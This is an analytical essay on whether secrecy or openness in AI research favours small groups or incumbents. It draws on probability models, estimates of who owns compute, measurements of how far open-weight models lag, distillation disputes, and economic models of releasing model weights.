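If r = 0.02, a lone researcher would need 50 years on average to find a particular idea. After five years, the lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of having found it, while a group of 50 has a 99.3 per cent chance. The group is about 10 times as likely to succeed if the AI requires one idea, 109 times as likely if it requires two, and 124,000 times as likely if it requires five. With five ideas, the group has a 97 per cent chance of success and the lone researcher has about one chance in 128,000.

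If chances simply rose with headcount, the advantage would be 50. The group does worse than that when only one idea is missing. Several of its members may find the same idea, and the group gains nothing from finding it twice. With one missing idea, the advantage can never exceed n. It is more than proportional only if

k > ln n / ln(q/p)

which here means k > 1.67, so two ideas are enough. The threshold depends on how hard the ideas are to find. These are the advantages of a group of 50 over five years:

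| Average time for a lone researcher to find a given idea | One idea | Two ideas | Five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 40 | 1,560 | 97 million |
| 50 years | 10 | 109 | 124,000 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 2.5 | 10 |

When ideas are easy to find, a lone researcher has a fair chance of finding them all, and the group's advantage becomes more than proportional only if building the AI requires at least nine ideas. When ideas are very hard to find, the group's advantage is enormous but may not matter much, because even the group is unlikely to succeed. In the case where the advantage is 97 million, the group has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding within five years.

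### Finishing first

These ratios compare the chances of finishing within a deadline, but a monopoly depends more on who finishes first, which the model can also describe. Suppose a group of 50 competes with 50 people who each work alone, and everyone finds ideas at the same rate. Under secrecy, the group's members share ideas only with each other, and the people working alone share nothing. Under openness, all 100 researchers share every idea except the final one, which its discoverer keeps.

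| Ideas an AI takes | Chance that the group finishes first under secrecy | Chance that the group finishes first under openness |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 94% | 50% |
| Five | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Here the value of r affects only how long the race lasts, not who wins. Under openness the last idea is equally likely to come from any of the 100 researchers, so the group wins half the time and each lone researcher wins 1 per cent of the time. Openness therefore reduces the group's chance sharply if building the AI takes several ideas, and not at all if it takes one. This fits Bostrom's remark that secrecy would favour large groups unless the successful design were extremely simple.

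Any particular person in a garage would still be very unlikely to win. But there are many such people, and in this example the chance that one of them beats the large group rises from 6 to 50 per cent when two ideas are missing.

This result depends on the winner keeping the last idea secret. Under complete openness the winner would publish it too, and everyone could then build the AI. Those with the most compute could get the most out of it, so the status quo powers would benefit. A small group can gain control of the future only if people share their ideas until the last step and then stop, or if the AI improves so quickly once someone switches it on that publishing the last idea makes no difference.

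### How realistic the model is

Bostrom treats the key ideas as independent, but research usually builds on earlier research. If a researcher can look for each idea only after learning the one before it, secrecy is even worse for people working alone. With r = 0.02, this dependence raises the group's advantage after five years from 109 to 205 for two ideas, and from 124,000 to about 7 million for five.

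However, colleagues may also think alike, which reduces the group's advantage. People in one laboratory read the same papers and often pursue the same approach. If 50 of them find new ideas only as fast as ten independent researchers would, the group's advantage falls to 44 for two ideas, which is less than proportional to its size, but is still about 13,000 for five. Openness may cause some of the same overlap outside the laboratory, since people who start from the same published work may try the same next step.

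The formula also assumes that a group's members tell each other everything. Suppose the 50 researchers work in five teams of ten that never talk to each other. The chance that at least one team has all five ideas within five years is 41 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for a group that shares freely. A secretive laboratory has a reason to divide its staff like this, because an employee who knows only one idea can leak only one. Dividing staff to keep secrets from rivals may therefore reduce the advantage that secrecy gives a large group, although with these numbers the group would remain far ahead of anyone working alone.

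Bostrom says little about data in either argument. He explains that data is hard to assess because nobody knows which kind will matter most for progress, and because many important datasets are private while many others are public. In the example with three actors, if the firm had private data that tripled the value of its compute and all three used the best method, the firm would have 62 per cent of effective power, the state 34 and the challenger 3. Shared methods would still favour a status quo power, but it would be the firm, which has the best data, even though the state has more compute.

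### Whether finding ideas takes compute

Bostrom's two arguments treat compute and ideas as separate, but researchers may need compute to find ideas. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published show that Sutskever changed his mind about this. In February 2016 he thought that AI was out of reach because key ideas were missing, that such ideas came from top people, and that large computer clusters mattered less.

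In a June 2017 email, he estimated that 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He wrote that until recently a large cluster could run many experiments at once but could not make a single large one much faster, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, and the smallest cluster that could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wrote that several key ideas were still missing but that, judging by history, people would find them if they had enough hardware to test them in seven to ten days. He compared this to physicists' need for a big enough particle accelerator. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips at the time, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. Both emails asked for more hardware, so he had a reason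 to stress its importance.

There is also evidence that people with little compute can make major discoveries. In January 2018 Greg Brockman sent Musk a list of eight breakthroughs popular among AI practitioners, three of which came from graduate students. One was AlexNet, an image classifier that Sutskever had worked on as a student. But all three students had since moved to Google or OpenAI, and all three discoveries date from before 2015, when a university could still run competitive experiments. Small groups today may have to test their ideas on small models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that researchers without industrial-scale compute can study efficient methods but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems.

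If AI does more of the research, compute can also replace researchers. Axios reports in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) that Karpathy joined the AI company Anthropic in May 2026 to help launch a team that uses its model Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. In Bostrom's model, a developer that can run AI researchers increases n by buying compute, so a group with few people but a large data centre would no longer count as small.

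An advantage in computing power weakens the argument that openness helps small groups. In the race between a group of 50 and 50 people working alone, if more compute let each member of the group find ideas ten times as fast, the group would add the last idea 91 per cent of the time under openness, instead of 50 per cent. People outside large organisations would still do better than under secrecy, but existing powers would usually win.

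The argument that secrecy protects challengers from the owners of compute is weaker if those owners make many of the discoveries themselves. Pilz and colleagues expect this of large investors, who can afford big teams and attract top researchers. Suppose one of three actors, including a state and a challenger, discovers a method that multiplies compute by 12, and each actor's chance of discovering it is proportional to its compute. On average, the challenger has 3 per cent of effective power if the discoverer keeps the method secret and 6 per cent if it shares it, while the state has 62 per cent under secrecy and 59 per cent under sharing. Secrecy helps the challenger on average only if actors with little compute make a larger share of breakthroughs than their share of compute.

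## What is scarce today: computing power, methods or data

Bostrom left open whether a lack of compute or a missing idea would hold developers back. Recent evidence can help answer this. If compute is the main shortage, developers with little of it should trail even when they know the leaders' methods. A developer with a good secret method should be able to stay ahead of rivals with more compute if methods are the main shortage.

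### Who has the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google has the largest share, around 25 per cent of all the compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's compute runs on chips it designed itself, while the others rely mostly on Nvidia chips. These figures combine company disclosures with analysts' estimates and don't cover every chip.

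Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership, counting in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
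| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI has about 28 per cent of the total for these five, so no developer is close to having most of it. The ranking can also change quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and it has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

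Companies that rent out computing power gain some power over the AI developers that depend on it. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute doesn't go to frontier developers, the ones building the most capable models. An owner might redirect some of that compute to building such models itself, either by choice or because a government ordered it to.

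The differences between countries are larger. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article adapted from a podcast by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. But companies own most of the compute in the United States, so it gives the US government an advantage only to the extent that the government can direct those companies or deny chips to others.

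### What it costs to train a frontier model

Epoch AI estimates how many calculations developers used to train various models. It also combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The last column below gives the rough cost of those calculations, assuming an H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Model | Release | Calculations in training (trillion trillion) | ECI score | Rough cost of the training run |
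|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, closed) | February 2025 | 33 | 142 | $46 million |
| R1, updated version (DeepSeek, open-weight) | May 2025 | 4 | 142 | $6 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI, now SpaceXAI, closed) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 | $690 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 | $92 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 | $8 million |

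The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. Epoch AI gives no estimates for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5, which may have cost much more to train.

The cost of the final training run can make AI development look much cheaper than it is. DeepSeek claimed in January 2025 that it had trained its model for $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. But developers also pay for the experiments that lead up to a final run. OpenAI's 2025 compute budget was about $17 billion, judging by its plans for 2026, and roughly half of its compute went to research and training. On the assumptions in the table, GPT-5's final run would account for about 1 per cent of that half, or about 5 per cent if it cost five times as much.

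Sutskever argued in 2017 that people would find the missing ideas if they had enough hardware to test them. OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments in 2024, which fits that view. A shortage of compute therefore limits a developer's ability to find methods as well as to use them.

### How fast methods improve

One rough way to measure progress in methods is to find a later model that does at least as well as an earlier one with less compute. GPT-4 scored 126 on the ECI in March 2023 after 21 trillion trillion calculations, and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142 after about a fifth as many. If better methods explain the difference, they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of at least 2.1 a year.

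The true rate is probably higher, because R1 scored 16 points more than GPT-4, but it is hard to say how much higher. DeepSeek gained about four points between May and December 2025 with almost the same training compute, and Z.ai gained three between September and December with no more compute. Each of those scores has an uncertainty range about nine points wide or more. "Methods" in this calculation also includes better data and anything the developers learned from other companies' models.

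If compute efficiency improves 2.1 times a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about three years to match the leader's current model. Even if it improved tenfold a year, catching up would still take a year. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of its estimated compute. The field's general progress doesn't seem to be enough to explain this.

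Some leading developers also waste compute. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but scored slightly lower, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

A leader has to pay for its failed experiments. Suppose there are ten promising ideas for the next model, each costs $100 million to test, and only one works. A leader that tests all ten and then spends $100 million on the final training run pays $1.1 billion. A follower that knows which idea worked can test that one and train its own model for a total of $200 million.

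Others may not need to know the details of how a laboratory achieved a result in order to reproduce it. Once the laboratory has shown that the result is possible, they can be more confident that their own effort will succeed. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

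However, followers don't seem to save nearly as much as in the example. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working.

Larger laboratories can also copy DeepSeek, which developed and published techniques that make models cheaper to train and run. The companies with the most compute can hire the best people as well. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

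Secrecy protects challengers only if groups with little compute make more than their share of breakthroughs, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect that. It points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws (which predict how models improve with more compute and data) and reasoning models. But these examples can be misleading, because some companies that have a lot of compute today once had much less, as OpenAI did in 2017.

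### How methods get out

Rivals can pick up methods by reading papers, hiring each other's staff, hearing gossip, working backwards from what a new product does, or training on its outputs. Someone who stole a model's weights would avoid the training run, but would still need chips to run the model and methods to build its successor.

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later and was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a set of machine-learning tasks. R1 didn't completely catch up, but four months was fast compared with the more than a year that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took to match GPT-4.

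Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Several other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months. The idea behind o1 therefore gave OpenAI a lead of only months, even though it did not release the model's weights.

Distillation doesn't even require a follower to understand how the leader's model works. DeepSeek used it to pass on some of R1's abilities to several smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effect depended on the size of the smaller model:

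| Model | Active parameters (weights used at each step) | Score on AIME, a mathematics competition | Score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, middle | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The savings can be larger for a narrow skill. Distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably still has to train its model by trial and error.

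On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) says the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional access restrictions. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, which laboratories use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) called the case an unexpected development in a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

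Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) in The Korea Times reports that three US security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in September 2026, but these agencies are not neutral in the rivalry either.

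Even if the accusation is true, it is hard to tell how much the companies gained. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. The tokens from Claude could have helped MiniMax considerably in the later stages of training, but they would not have given it the chips or software it needed to do the rest.

A leader can limit distillation by hiding its model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts, or giving its best model only to selected customers. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with hidden reasoning. Restricting access to the best model is probably the most effective measure, but it gives up revenue that the leader may need to pay for compute.

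### How far behind open-weight models are

If methods leak quickly, open-weight models should stay close to the best closed ones. Several organisations have measured the lag, and their estimates range from four to eight months.

Epoch AI uses its general index. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source AI, used METR's data in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The data cover the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Two government bodies ran their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, in CAISI (2026), and a Z.ai model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).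 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate index of hacking skills.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| UK AISI | A long simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
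| Barry | Hacking skills overall | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| CAISI | General ability | About 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI | Hacking skills overall | About 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI | General ability | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears to trail American models depends heavily on the tests used. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public, so developers had less chance to prepare for them. A test also can't show which models are better when all the good ones score near 100 per cent. On one public mathematics test, V4 Pro got 96 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 99. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro got 44 per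 cent and GPT-5.5 got 78.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 did as well as a four-month-old closed model on UK AISI's short tasks, but only matched a model nearly seven months old on a simulated 32-step attack. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a separate visual reasoning test that used photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

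These figures all measure how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's open-weight ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this lag from the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which can be quite different. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took over eight months to make that improvement. A follower that advanced at the same speed would need about eight months to make up a four-month lag.

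The comparisons also mostly leave out unreleased models. If a company finishes a model months before selling it, or never sells it, the gap between what it has and what outsiders can download is larger than these figures show, and the unmeasured part could matter most for a monopoly.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task (cited by Özcan and colleagues). It later put the average at three months, and now puts it at four. On hacking, UK AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026.

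It is uncertain whether open-weight models will soon catch up with closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the difference would disappear in about 11 months. But Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and recent releases don't justify confidence in that forecast. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

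Kimi K3 was also much weaker than the best closed models on difficult hacking tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 41 software flaws to exploit. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain the gap, since a model can learn a great deal from another model's answers without learning to do the hardest tasks itself.

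Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, may now fall nine months behind the leading models. Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases because it lost access to rented chips in other Asian countries. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so a growing lag would not clearly show that compute is the bottleneck. Artificial Analysis also changed how it calculates its index, so the recent drop in Chinese models' scores relative to the leaders partly reflects the new tests.

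### Whether data is the bottleneck

There is less evidence about data. Developers of open-weight models have found plenty of general text so far. According to Epoch AI, the data they use per active parameter has roughly tripled each year since 2022, and recent models use about 20 times as much as a 2022 study implied would make the best use of training compute.

More specialised data may be harder to get. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires of open-source models. This is consistent with data being valuable, though companies might also withhold this information to avoid copyright claims.

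A shortage of data is partly a shortage of compute when the data comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A leader uses compute to create a good model, and followers can use its answers as data. If they lose access to those answers, they have to produce similar material themselves, which takes compute and skilled people.

### When AI does the research

The evidence so far comes from a period when people did most AI research. If AI systems take over more of that research, companies will be able to use compute more directly to develop new methods. Companies with the best models can also use them internally before anyone else has access.

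How much this increases a lead depends on how long new methods stay secret. Suppose methods make compute g times as productive each year at the normal pace of research, AI makes research s times as fast, and rivals learn each method after L years. If the leader and its rivals have equal compute, the leader's advantage in effective power is

g^(s × L)

With g = 2.1 and a four-month delay, the leader's advantage is about 1.3 times if AI doesn't speed up research, 1.6 times if it doubles the speed, and 12 times if it makes research ten times as fast, the speedup Gan assumes for the top of his scale. At that speed, a secret that lasts four months would be worth more than a tenfold advantage in compute is today.

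If no methods leaked, a leader working at twice its rivals' normal pace would multiply its advantage by 2.1 every year, or by about nine in three years. Leaks would limit the advantage as long as the delay before methods reached rivals did not grow. But rivals might find AI-generated methods harder to copy if few people outside the leading laboratory had worked on them.

In April 2026 Epoch AI thought AI's effect on research was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The lag figures are a partial test of whether a leader's secret gains have begun to compound. If they had, open-weight models should have fallen further and further behind, but in the first half of 2026 they were roughly as close as before, and closer on UK AISI's hacking tasks. The later signs of a wider gap could have other causes, including the loss of rented chips. However,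 a leader could be making such gains with models it has not released, and public comparisons would be slow to show it.

Most of this evidence favours Bostrom's first argument, that compute is the main shortage and that shared methods strengthen those who have it. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States, which has far more compute than China, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Chinese developers have trailed even though they could copy many of the leaders' methods.

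Compute explains less about how the richest developers rank against each other. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet its Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. A developer seems to need a great deal of compute to compete with the leaders, but once it has enough, better methods can put it ahead of a rival with more compute.

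The evidence is also stronger for firms than for states, because most of the largest owners of compute are companies. It is less informative about the last step to much more advanced AI. Reasoning models improved efficiency more than most other innovations did, and Epoch AI does not rule out that another breakthrough of that size could let a developer with a tenth of the compute catch up. If such a method were enough to build a decisive system within the four months or so before rivals copied it, a small group could still win.

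## Why firms give AI models away and what control they keep

Training a competitive model takes expensive compute, yet some companies let anyone download the weights for free. One reason is that they earn money from something else. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach ore it could not extract before. Other companies may copy the technique, but the inventor still profits from its own deposits. The deposits are a complementary asset because the invention makes them more valuable.

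A free AI model can increase sales for a company that sells the chips or cloud services people need to run it. According to a September 2026 analysis of open-weight models by the research firm RedMonk, summarised by the Japanese technology site @IT, IBM uses its Granite models to sell consulting and software, Nvidia uses its Nemotron models to sell chips, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract cloud customers.

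Suppose a company could make a profit of $100 million a year by selling access to a model. If it gives the model away instead, people spend an extra $600 million a year on computing to run it, and 30 per cent of that is profit for the cloud companies that provide it. A cloud company with 70 per cent of this business would gain $126 million, so it should give the model away. One with 10 per cent would gain only $18 million, so it should sell access. A firm therefore has the most reason to release weights when it already dominates the market for something people use with the model, such as computing. The release makes AI easier for others to use, but it also brings more business to a company that already had market power.

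DeepSeek and Moonshot are start-ups without a large business of this kind. *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites Mozilla figures showing that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4 per cent of the revenue. RedMonk considers the start-ups' finances even more precarious than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. China supports DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai through measures that include a state fund of about $8 billion, and it sees open-weight models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030. A challenger may be able to afford openness only because a state helps to pay for it.

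### Weakening rivals, setting standards and hiring

A free model can also hurt a rival that has to charge for its own. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models, whereas Google and Meta can fund theirs from advertising revenue. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) thought that the best hope for open-source AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness to weaken other large firms. They added that such a firm might also want to improve its products in neighbouring markets, recruit scarce AI researchers or influence industry standards.

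A standard is valuable because it makes later products easier to sell. Companies that have built their tools around one family of models will find its next version easier to adopt than a competitor's, even if that version costs money. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses the term "controlled openness" for conditional releases by companies such as Meta and DeepSeek, and treats promoting standards as one of their aims.

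Bostrom expects the most capable young researchers to have the strongest wish to publish, because they gain the most from showing what they can do. But a paper shows a researcher's skill about as well as a set of weights does, so recruitment better explains why firms publish their methods than why they give models away.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, consider two more benefits of openness. It can improve a developer's reputation, and it saves the developer the cost of running the model, because users run it on their own hardware. In their theory, a developer makes a general model and a specialist improves it for a particular use. The developer's profit at the two extremes, without any regulation, is:

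fully open: ε × (improved performance) − (starting performance)

almost fully closed: (δ − c) × (starting performance)

Here ε is the reputational value of each unit of performance, δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, and c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. The term subtracted from the open developer's profit is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, including managing its risks. This cost grows with performance.

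Suppose that ε and δ are both 0.5 and c is 0.1. The equations Qiu and colleagues use imply that a weak model, with a starting performance of 0.1, earns its developer 0.175 if fully open and 0.04 if almost fully closed. A strong model, with a starting performance of 1, loses 0.275 if fully open and earns 0.4 if almost fully closed. A strong model can attract paying customers without a specialist's help, so its developer has more to lose by giving it away.

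Some companies release only their weaker models openly. Google releases Gemma, a family of open-weight models, but keeps its stronger main Gemini models closed. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 without opening its flagships. Voluntary releases like these give outsiders useful tools but do little to reduce the developer's lead.

### Whether open models entrench large firms

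Widder, Whittaker and West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that "open" AI can entrench large firms. One reason to think so is that a few companies dominate chips and cloud computing and open models leave that dominance unchallenged, as *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) reports. A start-up that builds its product on a free model still has to buy or rent hardware to run it. If free models lead to more start-ups, the owners of the hardware get more customers.

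Azoulay and colleagues also expect large firms to dominate, but they doubt that technical openness has much to do with it. In their example, the patents on synthetic insulin formulations expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a company may know how to make a product and still be unable to compete.

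Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets that could keep newcomers out of AI: compute, infrastructure for serving models, safety procedures, control of benchmarks, private training data, and data from large numbers of users. In 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year, worth about $10 billion, to train its Llama models. Even if anyone could download the models, Meta would still control the hardware and therefore how it trained later versions. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expected newcomers mainly to build applications on top of models that large firms controlled. They wrote this before DeepSeek, a start-up with much less compute than Meta, released R1, so they may have underestimated how well a newcomer could compete.

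There is also evidence that open models do create competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites data from one marketplace where the balance between open and closed models shifts with their relative prices and capabilities, which suggests that customers treat them as substitutes. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* says that open-source models have substantially lowered barriers to entry. In July 2026 a coalition of companies and open-source organisations argued in an open letter to the US government that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and IBM, which all sell hardware, software or services that benefit from free models.

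The two sides are partly discussing different markets. Free models can force OpenAI to lower its prices, but they can also increase the use of AI, which strengthens chip sellers. Openness would then reduce market power over AI models while increasing it over computing power.

### How openness affects a customer's choice of supplier

A developer that wants to keep its customers must consider whether openness makes it easier for them to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) analyses this with three companies over two periods. In the first period, an incumbent is the only supplier of an AI model. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, pays to use the model and adapts it for its own product. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model, and the deployer can stay or switch.

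Openness in this theory means all the information, tools and rights that make a model easier to adapt, and the incumbent chooses how much of it to provide. If its openness is η, then in the first period the deployer can reach a product quality of Q₁ at a cost of

cQ₁² / (1 + η)

where c is a constant. Users make more use of a better product, so more openness leads to more adaptation, more use and more fees.

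However, what the incumbent publishes also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model later. It divides the cost of adapting that model by 1 + η. If the deployer stays, it benefits from its experience with the incumbent's model, which divides the cost by 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much it learns from use. In the second period the incumbent matches the entrant's low fee, and both are as open as possible. The deployer therefore stays if

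kQ₁ ≥ η

which means that it has learned at least as much about the incumbent's model as the incumbent's openness has saved it on the entrant's. The incumbent can satisfy this condition by publishing less. It can also lower its first fee, so that the deployer adapts the model more and learns more about it.

Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent uses one of three strategies. In one of their illustrations, the deployer earns 5 for each unit of use, the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5, c is 1, and the maximum openness is 1.5. Their formulas then give these results for three values of k:

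| Learning (k) | Strategy | First fee | First-period openness | Quality in first period | Quality in second period | Deployer's second supplier | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Entrant | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | Incumbent | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | Incumbent | 9.5 |

Under the Harvest strategy, the incumbent opens everything, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave, because keeping it would cost too much. Under Defend, the incumbent keeps the high fee but publishes much less, so the deployer cannot switch cheaply. Under Dominate, it charges so little at first that the deployer builds up a lot of experience, and the incumbent can then be quite open without losing the deployer. A developer that publishes a lot may therefore be about to lose its customers or be very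 confident of keeping them.

### The openness trap

If a government requires full openness when k is 0.26, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee at first. It raises that fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and quality in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1 even though the model is more open. Quality in the second period rises from 13.6 to 14.1 because the entrant's model becomes cheaper to adapt. Total welfare (the three companies' profits plus the benefit to users) falls by about 3 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

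In this illustration, the trap occurs only in a narrow range of k, from about 0.257 to 0.267 (the upper limit of the range analysed), and it never reduces welfare by more than 9 per cent. If the incumbent would otherwise choose Defend, the same requirement more than doubles welfare. The requirement also makes the deployer switch to the entrant in every case, including those where welfare falls. Someone who mainly fears monopoly power might therefore accept the loss of welfare to prevent a customer from being locked in.

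The trap can disappear if some of the deployer's experience is also useful with the entrant's model, because the incumbent then finds it harder to keep the customer with a low fee. It can also disappear if the incumbent's disclosures are less useful for adapting other models. In a version where the entrant has to pay to enter, requiring openness can still reduce welfare if entry is cheap. But with the values above, it raises welfare at intermediate entry costs, where the incumbent would otherwise have kept the entrant out.

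The theory leaves out much that could change these results. It assumes that the two AI models are about equally capable, although open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by months. The incumbent can choose between only two fees, and the entrant always charges the low one. The theory also assumes that the deployer ignores how its current work will affect its later costs, but a company worried about depending on one supplier might keep its tools compatible with several models from the start.

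Current laws don't require anything close to full openness either. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to give technical documentation to authorities and to companies that use their models, but the public gets only a summary of the training content. Rivals may gain little from documents that a regulator keeps confidential.

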